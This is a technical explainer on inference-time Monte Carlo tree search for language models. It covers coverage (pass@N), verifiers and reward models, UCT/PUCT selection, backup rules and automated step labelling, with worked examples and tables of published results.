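# Monte Carlo tree search over language-model solutions at inference time, with the answer chosen by reward model or tests

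## Background: finding a correct solution and recognising it

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for finding a good sequence of moves when there are too many sequences to try them all. It keeps a tree of the sequences it has tried, scores them, and then mostly explores the branches that have scored well. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to Coulom's work on computer Go and to AlphaGo, the Go program that brought it to prominence. With a language model there is no opponent, and a move is a piece of text, such as a step in a calculation, a block of code, or a whole draft of a solution. The search runs at inference time, while the model is working on one problem, and does not change the model's weights.

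The *policy model* is the language model that writes the text, and a *candidate* is one complete solution. Extra computation helps only if at least one candidate is correct and the system returns a correct one. Both conditions also apply without tree search, when a system draws N separate solutions to the same problem and returns one of them, and the arithmetic is easiest to see in that case.

### Why one prompt gives different solutions

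A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token it knows, and the software then draws one at random. Each draw changes the probabilities of everything after it, so if one run starts a counting problem by listing cases and another by counting the complement, the rest of their text may have almost nothing in common, including the final answer. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software draws a token other than the most likely one. At temperature 0 it should always take the most likely token, but Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) noted in *CodeMonkeys*, which describes a system for fixing software bugs, that the output of the commercial model they used could vary even then.

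How much variety is useful depends on the number of tries. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. For one of their models, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred, since only one of the hundred needs to work.

Let p be the probability that one sample solves a given problem. A model's *single-sample accuracy*, or pass@1, is the average of p over all the problems in a benchmark. This average doesn't show how much p varies between problems. Chen and colleagues give three HumanEval problems on which their 12-billion-parameter model had p values of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

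### Coverage, and the average that must not go into it

*Coverage*, or pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. For a single problem it follows from p in three steps, provided that the samples are independent draws from the same prompt:

- One sample fails with probability 1 − p.
- All N samples fail with probability (1 − p)^N.
- At least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N.

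If a model is wrong nine times in ten (p = 0.1), the chance that all N = 16 samples fail is 0.9^16, or about 0.19, so coverage is about 81%. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of at least one correct candidate rises steeply as p falls, from 22 at p = 0.1 to 230 at p = 0.01 and 2,302 at p = 0.001.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using a benchmark's average p can give the wrong coverage. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.1, for which the formula again gives 81% at N = 16. Actual coverage is about 49%, because the first half reaches about 97% and the second half stays at zero. More samples barely help, since nearly all problems in the first half already have a correct solution and more sampling won't produce one for the rest of the benchmark.

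Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that applying the formula to the average p gives an upper bound on coverage, which is exact only when every problem is equally hard. Problems in real benchmarks vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The model's average success rate is 27% per try, which would give 96% coverage at ten tries. Using each problem's measured rate instead gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

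Unequal difficulty also explains why coverage keeps rising over such a wide range of N. On any one problem, the chance that all N samples fail shrinks exponentially with N. Across a benchmark, the easy problems are soon solved, and those that remain have ever smaller p. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) for some constant b, the share of problems still unsolved falls only as N^(−b). If b is 0.5, halving that share takes four times as many samples.

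Measuring coverage needs some care too. Drawing exactly N samples per problem and checking for a success gives a noisy figure. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random subset of size N contains at least one of them:

pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 20 samples, 2 of them correct, the estimate for N = 10 is 76%. Plugging the observed rate of 0.1 into the earlier formula would give 65%, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. Both versions rest on independent draws, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so neither carries over to candidates that share part of their text.

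### Picking the candidate

Coverage is the score a system would get if an oracle picked from its candidates. A working system needs a *verifier*, which scores candidates without access to the reference answer. A proof checker such as Lean is the strictest kind, but it only accepts formal proofs. Most work on tree search relies on three other kinds. An *outcome reward model* is trained to score a complete solution, while a *process reward model* is trained to score each step. *Tests* run a candidate program on chosen inputs and check the outputs.

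*Best-of-N* samples N independent candidates and returns the one with the highest verifier score. *Majority vote*, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier and returns the most common final answer, even if it has less than half the votes. It suits problems whose answers are easy to compare, such as numbers, but does not transfer directly to programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

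Suppose five candidate solutions to a word problem give the answers 12, 12, 15, 18 and 20, and the correct answer is 15. The problem counts towards coverage because one candidate is correct. Majority vote returns 12 and fails. Best-of-5 succeeds only if the verifier gives its top score to the third candidate.

Iyengar writes the chance of success as a product: the probability that a correct candidate exists, times the probability that the system selects it if it exists. The second factor can flatter a poor selector, because on an easy problem nearly any choice is correct. A fairer yardstick starts from what one sample would have achieved anyway. The *share of the available gain* that a method captures is

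(selected − single) / (coverage − single),

where "selected" is the accuracy of the answers that the system actually returns. If single-sample accuracy is 40%, coverage is 70% and selected accuracy is 58%, the method has captured 18 of 30 available points, or 60%. A perfect selector scores 100% and a random pick from the pool scores 0, since a random pick is no better than a single sample. A bad verifier can push the figure below zero.

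The CodeMonkeys results show how the two measures differ. Ehrlich and colleagues generated ten candidate repairs for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects. At least one repair was correct for 69.8% of the issues, and their system returned a correct one for 57.4%, or about 82% of the issues where success was possible. Picking a repair at random would have scored 45.8%, so the system captured only about half of the possible gain over random selection.

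The starting point matters when comparing published figures. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, define a very similar "realization ratio" but start from majority vote instead of a single sample, so their ratio measures how much a verifier adds to voting.

### What repeated sampling achieved

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran experiments that made this split hard to ignore. They used five sets of problems: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), the harder MATH, formal proofs in Lean, programming contests, and SWE-bench Lite, another set of real bug reports. On the first four, they drew 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models. On the bug reports, where one attempt is a long exchange between the model and a code-editing tool, they made only 250 attempts per problem, with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct.

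Coverage rose smoothly on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Very weak models gained the most in relative terms. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. But no Pythia model solved any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples, so for these models those problems are like the p = 0 half of the hypothetical benchmark above.

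Brown and colleagues treat higher coverage as a higher success rate for proofs and code, because a checker can test every candidate. This is sound for Lean, but for bug reports it assumes that the system is allowed to run the same tests that are later used to judge its answer. Someone fixing a new bug doesn't have those tests. CodeMonkeys had to write its own tests, so its results are a more realistic guide to what a system can return.

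The word problems had no checker, and selection levelled off early. Brown and colleagues tried majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Voting plateaus because, as N grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong, more samples won't correct it. Bay and Yearick drew 256 samples from a one-billion-parameter model for each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at about 45% by roughly 64 samples. A good reward model could avoid this plateau by spotting a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples, but the one in the 2024 experiments could not. Early plateaus are also common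 in later data. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, examined 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median best-of-N curve comes within about three points of its best value by N = 10.

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) shows formally that, without outside information about the problem, no selector can be guaranteed to beat chance in every case, however many samples it chooses from. A better signal can improve selection a great deal. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and model judges into one weighted score, called Weaver, and applied it to 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The table compares this with the other cases, and its last column is derived from the three before it.

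| Work and task | N | How it selects | Single | Coverage | Selected | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, HumanEval | 100 | model's own average log-probability | 37.7% | 77.5% | 44.5% | 17% |
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 100 | most improved of three methods | 27% | 82.9% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Brown and colleagues, MATH | 10,000 | same | 27% | 98.4% | 41.4% | 20% |
| Yue and Qu, geometry | 16 | vote weighted by a verifier | 24.2% | 68.9% | 38.0% | 31% |
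| Ehrlich and colleagues, bug reports | 10 | generated tests, then a model | 45.8% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 48% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four benchmarks | 100 | majority vote | 68.4% | 91.9% | 72.2% | 16% |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four benchmarks | 100 | Weaver | 68.4% | 91.9% | 87.7% | 82% |

The rows differ in model, task and N, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because both selectors choose from the same model's answers to the same questions, and their results differ by more than 15 points. The share can fall even when accuracy rises, as it did in the two MATH rows, where accuracy rose slightly but coverage rose much faster.

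Coverage can overstate how many problems a model has solved soundly when only the final answer is checked. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to grade-school problems that ended in the right number and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. The result was very different on hard geometry, where Yue and Qu used a model as a critic to check one correct-answer solution for each of 195 problems. It rated the derivation as supported in only 12. The critic may be too harsh, but some of the "available gain" on such problems probably comes from correct answers reached by luck, which a careful verifier should reject.

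### What a tree adds

Independent sampling starts each candidate from scratch, so nothing learned from one affects the next. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue et al., 2025) describes this as exploration without exploitation. Tree search builds on good beginnings and uses early scores to choose where to sample next. As a made-up example, suppose a solution has two halves of equal length. The first half is right 10% of the time, the second is right 20% of the time after a good first half, and a bad first half never leads to a correct solution. Then p is 0.02, and 16 complete solutions give coverage of about 28%. For the same amount of text, a search could write 16 first halves, keep the best one, and write 16 endings for it. If the scores always identify a good first half, the chance of reaching a correct solution is about 79%. If the scores are worthless and the search keeps a first half at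 random, the chance is about 10%, well below independent sampling. The verifier in a tree search therefore affects which candidates are generated as well as which one is chosen.

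## Building the tree: nodes, selection, expansion and backup

Researchers developed most of the machinery of tree search for board games, and some of it needs changing before it works on text.

### From Go to text

A Go position is hard to judge before the game ends. Monte Carlo evaluation estimates its value by finishing the game many times with random moves and averaging the results. In 2006, Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* arranged these random games in a tree. Each node stored the number of games that had passed through it and the sum of their scores, and later games favoured the moves that had scored well. Some earlier programs permanently cut moves that looked bad after a few games, so an unlucky start could remove the best move. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, tried weak-looking moves less often but never ruled them out, and it won a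 computer-Go tournament.

In the same year, Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced a rule for choosing moves called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). The rule treats each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where a player has to split the pulls between the machine that looks best and others that might be better. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the chance of UCT picking the wrong first move goes to zero as the number of iterations grows.

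AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, evaluates positions with a neural network instead of random games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 search iterations for every move it played. A language model can already supply the first of these outputs, because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations. Baier points out in *Research Summary* that the search needs only a model that can generate samples, not explicit rules for how one state leads to the next.

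A search over text has no opponent, so it looks for the highest score at every level of the tree. A Go program has to reverse the sign of a value at every other level, because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Moves in a text search also involve no chance, since adding a given step to a given text always produces the same longer text.

A search over text has far more possible moves than a search over a board game. AlphaZero chose among 362 moves in Go and 4,672 encoded moves in chess, so its network could give each one a probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token step could be any of about 10^90 strings. The search can't list them all, so it samples a handful of next steps from the policy model and treats those as the only moves.

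In most systems this list stays fixed afterwards, so that part of the tree never includes a good step that was left off it. If one sample in ten would be a good next step, the chance of getting none is 53% with six samples, 12% with 20 and about 0.5% with 50. The proof for UCT therefore guarantees only the best of the sampled steps, as judged by whatever scores the search uses.

### What a node holds

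The designer decides how much text each move adds. If a move is a single token, the search can list all the moves, or at least the few dozen most likely ones, but the tree becomes deep. A 200-token solution is 200 levels down, and a search that runs ten iterations before fixing each token calls its scorer up to 2,000 times. Most nodes also end mid-sentence, where there may be little to evaluate.

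A reasoning step is the more common choice for mathematics. The software usually cuts the text at line breaks, so the same 200-token solution might be only eight levels deep. Each expansion takes more compute, because the policy model has to write several whole steps, and the sampled steps cover only a tiny part of what it could have written. Systems also differ in what they pass to the scorer. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, distinguish nodes that hold the entire text so far, which give the scorer the full context, from nodes that hold only the current state and the latest step, which keep its input short.

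A node can also hold a complete solution, with each child a revision of its parent. Tests or an outcome reward model can then score every node directly, but the language model must generate a full solution for each new node.

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) built a system called TS-LLM and ran it on five tasks whose trees differ greatly in width and depth. The last column of the table gives the number of paths in a full tree, which is the width raised to the power of the depth.

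| Task | One move | Maximum width | Maximum depth | Paths in a full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | sentence | 6 | 8 | 1.7 million |
| Game24 (make 24 from four numbers) | sentence | 20 | 4 | 160,000 |
| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | sentence | 6 | 15 | 5 × 10^11 |
| Chat replies scored by a reward model | token | 50 | 64 | 5 × 10^108 |
| Chess endgames | sentence (a chess move) | 5 | 50 | 9 × 10^34 |

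They set the depth for GSM8K at about the 99th percentile of the number of lines in the policy model's solutions. Game24 always takes four steps. They chose the widths by trial and error, starting from six and widening the tree to see whether the improvement justified the extra tokens. On GSM8K, a width of ten was hardly better than six. On Game24, where a wrong first operation can make the remaining steps useless, going from six to 50 raised one variant's accuracy from 41.6% to 74.5%.

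### The loop

In pseudocode, with w for the width, a basic version looks like this:

```
root = a node holding the problem
repeat until the search budget runs out:

    # select: walk down to a node without children
    node = root;  path = empty
    while node has children:
        a = the step from node with the highest UCT or PUCT score
        add (node, a) to path
        node = the child that a leads to

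    # expand
    if node is not a finished solution:
        sample w next steps from the policy model; drop duplicates
        attach each as a child with N = 0

    # evaluate
    v = score of node, from a value model or a rollout

    # back up
    for each (s, a) in path:
        N(s, a) = N(s, a) + 1
        Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (v - Q(s, a)) / N(s, a)
```

N counts visits, and the last line keeps Q equal to the average of all the scores backed up through that step. Sources name and count the phases differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation. "Simulation" comes from the random games used in Go, and "backpropagation" here is unrelated to the algorithm of that name for training neural networks. Feng and colleagues count three phases because they treat expansion and evaluation as one.

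Selection sometimes reaches a finished solution that the search has already scored. There is nothing to expand, so the search goes straight to backup. If the scorer is deterministic, that iteration only adds the same score to the averages again.

### Choosing a branch

UCT picks the step a that maximises

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

PUCT, the rule in AlphaZero-style searches, picks the step that maximises

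Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √( Σ_b N(s, b) ) / ( 1 + N(s, a) ).

The symbols are:

- s is the current node and a is one of the steps available there.
- Q(s, a) is the value of that step so far, usually the average score of everything below it.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken step a from s, and N(s) is the number of times it has visited s.
- Σ_b N(s, b) is the total number of visits to all the steps b available at s, including a.
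- P(s, a) is the prior: the probability that the policy model gives to step a.
- c is a constant that sets how much exploration counts against value.

Both rules add a bonus to Q. The bonus shrinks as the search revisits a step and slowly grows while it visits other steps, so the search eventually returns to rarely visited steps.

The UCT bonus comes from a bound on how far an average is likely to fall below the true mean. Suppose a slot machine's payouts lie between 0 and 1 and its odds never change. After t pulls across all machines, n of them on this one, the probability that its true mean exceeds its average so far by √(2 ln t / n) or more is at most t^−4. In a tree, the odds for a step change as the search gets better at choosing what comes after it. Most of Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof deals with this drift, and they show that a bonus of the same form, with a suitable constant, still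 works.

Instead of a bound of this kind, PUCT uses a bonus proportional to the policy model's prior, so a step with a prior of 0.5 gets five times the bonus of an equally visited step with a prior of 0.1. The prior matters because searches over text are short. UCT's formula divides by zero for an unvisited step, and the usual fix is to try every step once. At a node with 20 steps, that takes 20 visits before the formula can be used to choose a step, while PUCT can skip unlikely steps.

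The raw prior for a whole step is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is tiny. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) rescales the probabilities of the sampled steps to add up to 1. This fixes the scale but still favours short steps. For example, if two steps are sampled and every token has a probability of 0.8, a 20-token step gets a rescaled prior of about 0.90 and a 30-token step gets about 0.10.

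Suppose a node has three possible first steps and c is 1. After four visits, the square root in PUCT is 2.

| | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Visits N | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean value Q | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| PUCT bonus | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| PUCT score | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| UCT score | 1.23 | 1.88 | 1.38 |

Both rules select the second step, so the search expands that branch, but they differ on the runner-up. UCT ranks the third step above the first because the third has had fewer visits, even though the policy model assigns it a low probability and its only score was poor.

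The constant has to suit the scale of the scores. Wei and colleagues give 1 to 4 as typical values for PUCT in mathematics. Feng and colleagues trained their value models for reasoning on scores from −1 to 1. They tried 0.3 and 3, and kept 3 for GSM8K and Game24 and 0.3 for the logic puzzles. For chess endgames they set the constant to 0, which removes the bonus, so the search always follows the highest value. In their formula, the constant also grows with the number of visits, as in the game-playing programs, but by less than 0.003 after 50 visits.

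A slot-machine rule may not be right for tree search. A gambler loses money on every bad pull, but in a search, as Coulom noted, it doesn't matter how often the program tries bad moves if it settles on a good one in the end. Domshlak and Feldman argue in *To UCT, or not to UCT?* that UCT is unlikely to be the best fit for this kind of decision.

### Scoring the new node

The classic way to evaluate a new node is a rollout, in which the policy model finishes the solution from that node and the search scores the result. A finished solution is easier to judge than a partial one, and if it is a program, the search can run the visible tests. But a rollout has to generate all the remaining text, and one rollout gives little information. If a partial solution would end correctly 30% of the time, the score from a single rollout, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, has a standard deviation of 0.46. Averaging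 21 rollouts reduces it to 0.1.

A value model predicts how a partial solution will turn out without generating any text. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on solutions sampled from the policy model, labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The estimate is quick and avoids the randomness of a single rollout, but it may be consistently wrong. If the model overrates a certain kind of bad argument, running it again on the same text won't help, whereas more rollouts bring their average closer to the true success rate.

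*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presented RAP (Reasoning via Planning), an early system that used no trained scorer and instead scored steps by prompting the same Llama model that wrote them. For a word problem, each step is a smaller question about some unknown quantity. The model answers the question several times, and the first part of the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. The second part is the probability the model gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether the question is helpful. RAP combines the two parts as a weighted geometric mean, so a step needs to do reasonably well on both to score well overall.

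RAP also uses rollouts. From a new node, it samples several next steps, follows the one with the best score, and repeats this until the solution is finished. During rollouts it leaves out the agreement score, which would need several answers at every step. It uses a similar quick score as the starting value for actions the search hasn't tried yet, so UCT has a value to use before the first visit.

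Hao and colleagues describe a block-stacking puzzle in which the loop recovers from a mistake. The model first proposed putting the orange block on the red one, which met one goal but made the other unreachable. When the model wrote out a single plan, it got stuck there. RAP made the same mistake in its first iterations, then tried other first moves and found a plan that worked.

Prompted scores are convenient but depend on the model's ability to judge its own work. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a value model trained from Llama 2 7B guided the search better than prompted scores from either Llama 2 7B or the stronger GPT-3.5.

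### Average or maximum backup

In the example, the search has gone down the second branch. Suppose the new leaf it reaches there scores only 0.1. With average backup, the value of the second step drops from 0.7 to (0.7 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. With maximum backup, a step keeps the best score found below it, so the value stays at 0.7. The second step now has two visits and the node has five. Assume that both earlier visits to the first step returned 0.4, so its average and its maximum are the same. The new PUCT scores are:

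| Backup | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The search moves to the first step next if it uses the average, but stays with the second if it uses the maximum. This result depends on which rewards produced the first step's average. If its two visits had returned 0.2 and 0.6, its maximum would be 0.6 and its PUCT score 0.97, and the search would move there under either rule.

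The argument for backing up the maximum value is that the search needs only one good solution and has no opponent. Suppose a step has six continuations, one correct and five hopeless, and the scorer gives the correct one 1 and the others 0. After one visit to each, the average is 1/6, which makes the step look poor even though the search has already found the correct continuation.

Taking the maximum selects for lucky errors as well as good solutions. If six continuations are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.13 too high on average. With 100 continuations, it will be about 0.25 too high. A heavily searched branch can therefore look better than a lightly searched one just because more of its continuations have been scored. Averaging lets these errors cancel. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a reason why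 AlphaZero's search worked well with a neural network. The standard chess method passes the value of the best line of play up the tree, which tends to carry the largest errors to the top.

Coulom measured both effects in Go by comparing each estimate with a better one from twice as many random games. After 128 games, the average was typically off by 6.4 points and the maximum by 41.7, with the maximum nearly always too high. The average was a little too low throughout. The maximum became more accurate than the average only between 33,000 and 66,000 games, and Crazy Stone used a mixture that shifted gradually from the average to the maximum. Searches over text are much shorter, typically 16 to 128 rollouts in mathematics according to Wei and colleagues, which suggests using the average. But text trees are narrower than Go's, and a trained scorer should be less noisy than a random game, so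 the maximum probably becomes more accurate after fewer rollouts than in Go.

Averaging is less pessimistic in a long search than in the six-continuation example, because the selection rule keeps sending visits to the better steps, which increasingly dominate the average. For UCT, Kocsis and Szepesvári show that the remaining bias shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, where n is the number of visits.

Wei and colleagues recommend backing up averages or sums for mathematics, where a reward model provides the score, and the maximum for code, where tests provide it. That seems sensible as long as the tests are good, but a weak test suite can pass a wrong program, and maximum backup will then keep that branch's high score. RAP combines averages and maximums on word problems. It averages the step scores along each path, so long solutions don't win by adding up more scores, and then gives each step the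 value of the best path through it.

### Restarting from the root or committing to a step

The search also needs a rule for how often to restart. Feng and colleagues tested two AlphaZero-style variants that both back up a value model's estimate without waiting for a finished solution.

MCTS-α runs a few iterations from the current node, five on the reasoning tasks and ten on chat replies and chess, then appends the most visited step to the answer and continues from there. It can't undo a step after adding it. MCTS-Rollout starts every iteration from the original problem and stops when it has enough complete answers or reaches a limit, which on GSM8K was 51,200 generated tokens per problem. Despite its name, it doesn't need to run rollouts to the end of the solution.

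Committing to each step keeps the amount of computation predictable, since the number of iterations is at most the depth times the iterations per step. But if each choice is right 95% of the time and a wrong one can't be undone, eight choices in a row are all right only 66% of the time. MCTS-Rollout can revise the first step after seeing how the fifth turns out. On GSM8K it used about 3,400 tokens per problem, compared with 561 for MCTS-α and 98 for a single solution. On the shallower Game24 trees, it used 670 tokens to MCTS-α's 412. MCTS-Rollout was more accurate than MCTS-α on Game24 but less accurate on GSM8K.

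Choosing the most visited step, as AlphaZero also does in matches, is more reliable than choosing the one with the highest value. A step with one visit and a score of 0.9 may have been lucky, while a step that averages 0.8 over 30 visits has been tested far more. Visit counts can mislead too. Ugadiarov and colleagues found that with large budgets PUCT can concentrate its visits on a few steps and ignore better ones. They replaced it at the root with Sequential Halving, which divides visits evenly among the steps and drops the weaker half after each round.

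### Beam search and best-first search

Simpler searches can use the same nodes and scorer. Beam search works level by level, extending every partial solution it holds, keeping the best few results and permanently discarding the rest. Best-first search keeps every unexpanded node in one queue and extends the one with the highest score, so it can return to an early alternative that beam search would have discarded. Neither method updates a node's score after the scorer first assigns it. In the worked example, best-first search would avoid the leaf that scored 0.1, but that result wouldn't count against the other continuations of the second step. Average backup lowers the value of the whole branch, which is useful if the leaf was bad because the second step was bad, but a mistake if the leaf was just one poor continuation. Backup may have little to correct when the tree is shallow and the scorer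 judges early steps well. Feng and colleagues found that following the highest-valued step at each level was about as accurate as MCTS-α on GSM8K and Game24, but MCTS-α was more accurate on the deeper trees.

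## Scoring reasoning with a reward model

Selection and backup use only the numerical value of a score, so the search runs the same way whatever the score means. But a score for a piece of reasoning can estimate several different things, and a score that predicts one of them well may be poor at predicting another.

### What each scorer predicts

| Scorer | What it reads | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
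| Outcome reward model | the problem and a complete solution | the probability that the solution is correct |
| Process reward model | the problem, the steps so far and one new step | the probability that the new step is correct |
| Value model | the problem and a partial solution | the probability of reaching a correct answer from here |

A correct step can still make a solution unreachable. In Game24, a player must make 24 using each of four numbers exactly once. If the numbers are 6, 6, 6 and 6, the step 6 ÷ 6 = 1 is correct arithmetic, but it leaves 1, 6 and 6, which can't make 24. A process reward model should score this step near 1, and a value model should score it near 0. The step 6 + 6 = 12 is also correct and leaves 12, 6 and 6, which add up to 24, but a search guided only by correctness can't distinguish it from the first step.

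In most mathematics, a correct step leaves a solution possible but may not bring it any closer. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) ran into this in *Let's Verify Step by Step* when they paid people to label the steps of model-written solutions. In an early phase, solutions continued from steps the annotators had accepted, and they often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made very little progress. Conversely, a wrong step can have a high value if the policy model usually corrects the mistake later.

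The value of a partial solution can also depend on which model finishes it. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) defines value as 1 if any continuation leads to a correct and validly reasoned solution, and 0 otherwise. By that definition, 6 + 6 = 12 has a value of 1 for every policy model. For a search with a small budget, it is more useful to know the probability that its own policy model will find such a continuation, which could be 90% for a strong model and 5% for a weak one.

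Some labelling rules mix correctness with value. *AutoPRM* (2024) follows earlier work by Uesato and colleagues in counting a step as an error if it is incorrect or if the correct solution can't be reached without revising it. Under this rule, 6 ÷ 6 = 1 is an error when it puts the correct solution out of reach, even though the arithmetic is right.

### Outcome labels and human step labels

To train an outcome reward model, researchers sample solutions from a policy model and compare each final answer with the reference answer. The label y is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reward model outputs a probability r, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

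−[ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ].

These labels are easy to produce, but a 0 doesn't show where a solution went wrong, and a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still gets a 1.

Lightman and colleagues' outcome model predicts after every token whether the final answer will be correct. They score a complete solution using only the last prediction. The earlier predictions estimate a partial solution's chance of success, so a model trained this way can also serve as a value model.

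*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of an error that an outcome model missed. In an exam question about an arithmetic sequence starting at 18, one solution added six eighteens, got 90 instead of 108, and reached a wrong answer. The outcome model scored this solution 0.84 and a correct one only 0.73. The paper's process reward model scored the faulty step 0.53 and later steps 0.38, while the quoted steps from the correct solution scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

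Lightman and colleagues trained their process reward model on human labels. Annotators read a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral (correct but making no progress), usually stopping at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions were wrong but rated highly by the latest version of the reward model, because training on obvious mistakes would have improved it little. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

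The trained model outputs a probability after each step, and a single pass over a complete solution gives all the step scores. Lightman and colleagues tested it on recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions per question. The process model got 72.9% right, the outcome model 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the team also trained smaller models on identical ones, labelled by the large process model instead of human annotators. Training on step labels gave better results than training on outcome labels at every dataset size. They attribute this to the extra information in a step label. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labelling one more of them as wrong adds little information.

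Later models show a much smaller difference on complete solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two 72-billion-parameter reward models at choosing among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks. The process model averaged 69.3% and the outcome model 68.9%. The gap was much larger on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there isn't one. The process model's F1 score was 78.3 and the outcome model's was 38.9, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without. Finding errors matters more in a tree search than in best-of-N, because the search has to judge unfinished solutions.

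### Labels from continuations

Human labels are expensive, so Wang and colleagues generated labels for each step automatically. A language model called the completer finishes the solution several times from a given step, and software checks the final answers. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 8 continuations are correct, the soft label is 3/8 = 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

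If each continuation from a step has probability p of being correct, soft labels average p, while hard labels from eight continuations average 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is the coverage of eight attempts from that step. The hard-label average is 0.98 for a step with p = 0.375 and almost exactly 1 for a step with p = 0.9, so a model trained on hard labels can barely distinguish the two steps. This doesn't matter for catching mistakes, but the difference could help a search choose between two sound steps.

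Labelling every step takes a lot of computation. A 16-step solution needs 128 continuations at 8 per step. OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reduces the computation by using binary search to look for the first error. It starts in the middle of a wrong solution. If any continuation from there is correct, the method assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half. If none is correct, it searches the first half. Finding the error among 16 steps takes four rounds, or 32 continuations.

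OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations in a tree and uses a variant of PUCT to choose which incorrect continuation to examine next. It favours those that start from a partial solution with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the policy model could have avoided. With equal computation, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 for the step-by-step method. Binary search alone would make labelling only about four times more efficient on a 16-step solution, so most of this 75-fold gain probably comes from reusing continuations.

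Weighting votes by OmegaPRM scores improved final accuracy modestly. On 500 MATH problems, an unweighted vote among 64 solutions raised Gemini Pro's accuracy from about 51% to 67.2%. Weighting the vote by OmegaPRM scores raised it to 69.4%, while weighting it with a model trained on PRM800K gave 67.6%.

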